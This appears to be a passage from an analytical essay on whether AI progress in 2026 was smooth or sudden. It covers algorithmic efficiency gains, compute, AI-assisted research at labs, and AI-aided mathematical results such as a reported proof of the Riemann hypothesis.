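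The trend in the Epoch index hardly changed in 2026, while OpenAI's loss was falling seven times faster. Mowshowitz argues that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, and that pretraining then began improving again. If so, the sources of progress can change greatly while the overall trend stays steady.

### Algorithms, computing power and AI researchers

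*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that better algorithms raise compute efficiency about sixfold a year. Kaplan likewise thinks that most of the recent gains in capability have come from better algorithms. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that outside estimates of their training compute were usually too high.

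Google DeepMind's model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index, which had until then risen steadily. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). That resembles the resource explanation for AlphaGo, though on a much smaller scale. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told The News International that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

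AI's contribution to research could speed up progress further. AP (2026) reported that METR had concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this conclusion properly.

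METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic had good reason to buy more computers for its faster researchers to use. He relies on a simple model:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. On either account, the effect so far is a change in that rate. Progress would look more like a jump only if each improvement in AI sped up the next enough to compress years of research into weeks.

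### What would a sudden efficiency gain be worth?

The sixfold yearly rate gives a way to compare a new algorithm with the existing trend:

years of progress = ln(efficiency gain) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

If algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed sixfold each year, a method that cut it tenfold at once would equal about 1.3 years of progress (ln 10 ÷ ln 6). A 50-fold cut, like KataGo's in Go, would equal about 2.2 years. A ten-year discontinuity would require a roughly 60-million-fold cut (6¹⁰).

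| Yearly efficiency gain | Sudden tenfold gain | Sudden 50-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

These figures cover only algorithms. If developers also quadrupled their computing power each year, the overall rate would be 24-fold a year, and a 50-fold gain would equal only 1.2 years of progress. The calculation also assumes that the new method adds to existing improvements instead of replacing some of them, and that it arrives all at once. If it took a year to perfect, that year would have to be subtracted. People would notice the gain soonest if a company could apply it to computers it already owned, as in the compute overhang argument.

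The most important assumption is that a gain found in small experiments holds at the scale of the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that some gains depend strongly on scale. They started from an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2.5 each year. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, those innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10, and other known improvements added less than another factor of 10.

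Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The transformer's advantage grows with training compute. By including this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold. A single invention can therefore look modest when it appears and later account for much of a smooth trend, as developers train larger models. Steady growth is thus weaker evidence against breakthroughs than it seems.

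Scale dependence also affects the sixfold estimate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its algorithms from the previous year would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the gain is about 3.3 times. If the company tests the new algorithms with the 10²⁵ operations it used the year before, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. The difference comes from the growth in computing power. Davidson guesses that this bias is small when companies measure progress every few months, but he would like them to publish the data.

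### Mathematics in 2026

The most dramatic results of 2026 were in mathematics. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, most of them from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

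On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI described in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

It is hard to say which trend these results broke, because a famous conjecture is either open or proved and has no past rate of progress. Mathematics benchmarks do measure progress over time, and they show no comparable jump. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's index, only four points above its overall score. That gap equals about three months of progress at the current rate. OpenAI's unreleased model may be better, but it has no published score.

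Steady improvement can still cause a sharp rise in discoveries. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a typical open problem. Given 4,000 problems, it solves about four. If its odds of success improve 100-fold, its chance rises to 9% and it solves over 360. The same improvement would raise its chance on an easier benchmark question from 9% to 91%. Researchers might treat the first four solutions as curiosities, but 360 would change the field, even if the model's ability had grown at a constant rate.

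One measure from pure mathematics does have a useful history, the record rank of an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how rich its rational solutions are. Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The record had risen by only one in the 18 years before 2024, and at that rate the new record came about fifty years early. But it had risen from 12 to 29 between 1982 and 2024, and at that rate it came only about five years early. As with AlphaGo, whether this counts as a jump depends on how much of the past is included. The searches also used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, so AI did not have to invent one.

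Computer checking made the large proofs usable. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the first release, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of OpenAI's papers also came with code that a computer can check.

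Lean scores mathematical proofs automatically, as the rules of Go score a game. It works for any theorem stated in its language, whereas AlphaEvolve needed a separate evaluator for each problem. But Lean doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving, and it can't score the many kinds of work that don't end in a proof. METR tried one such kind of work by asking models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.
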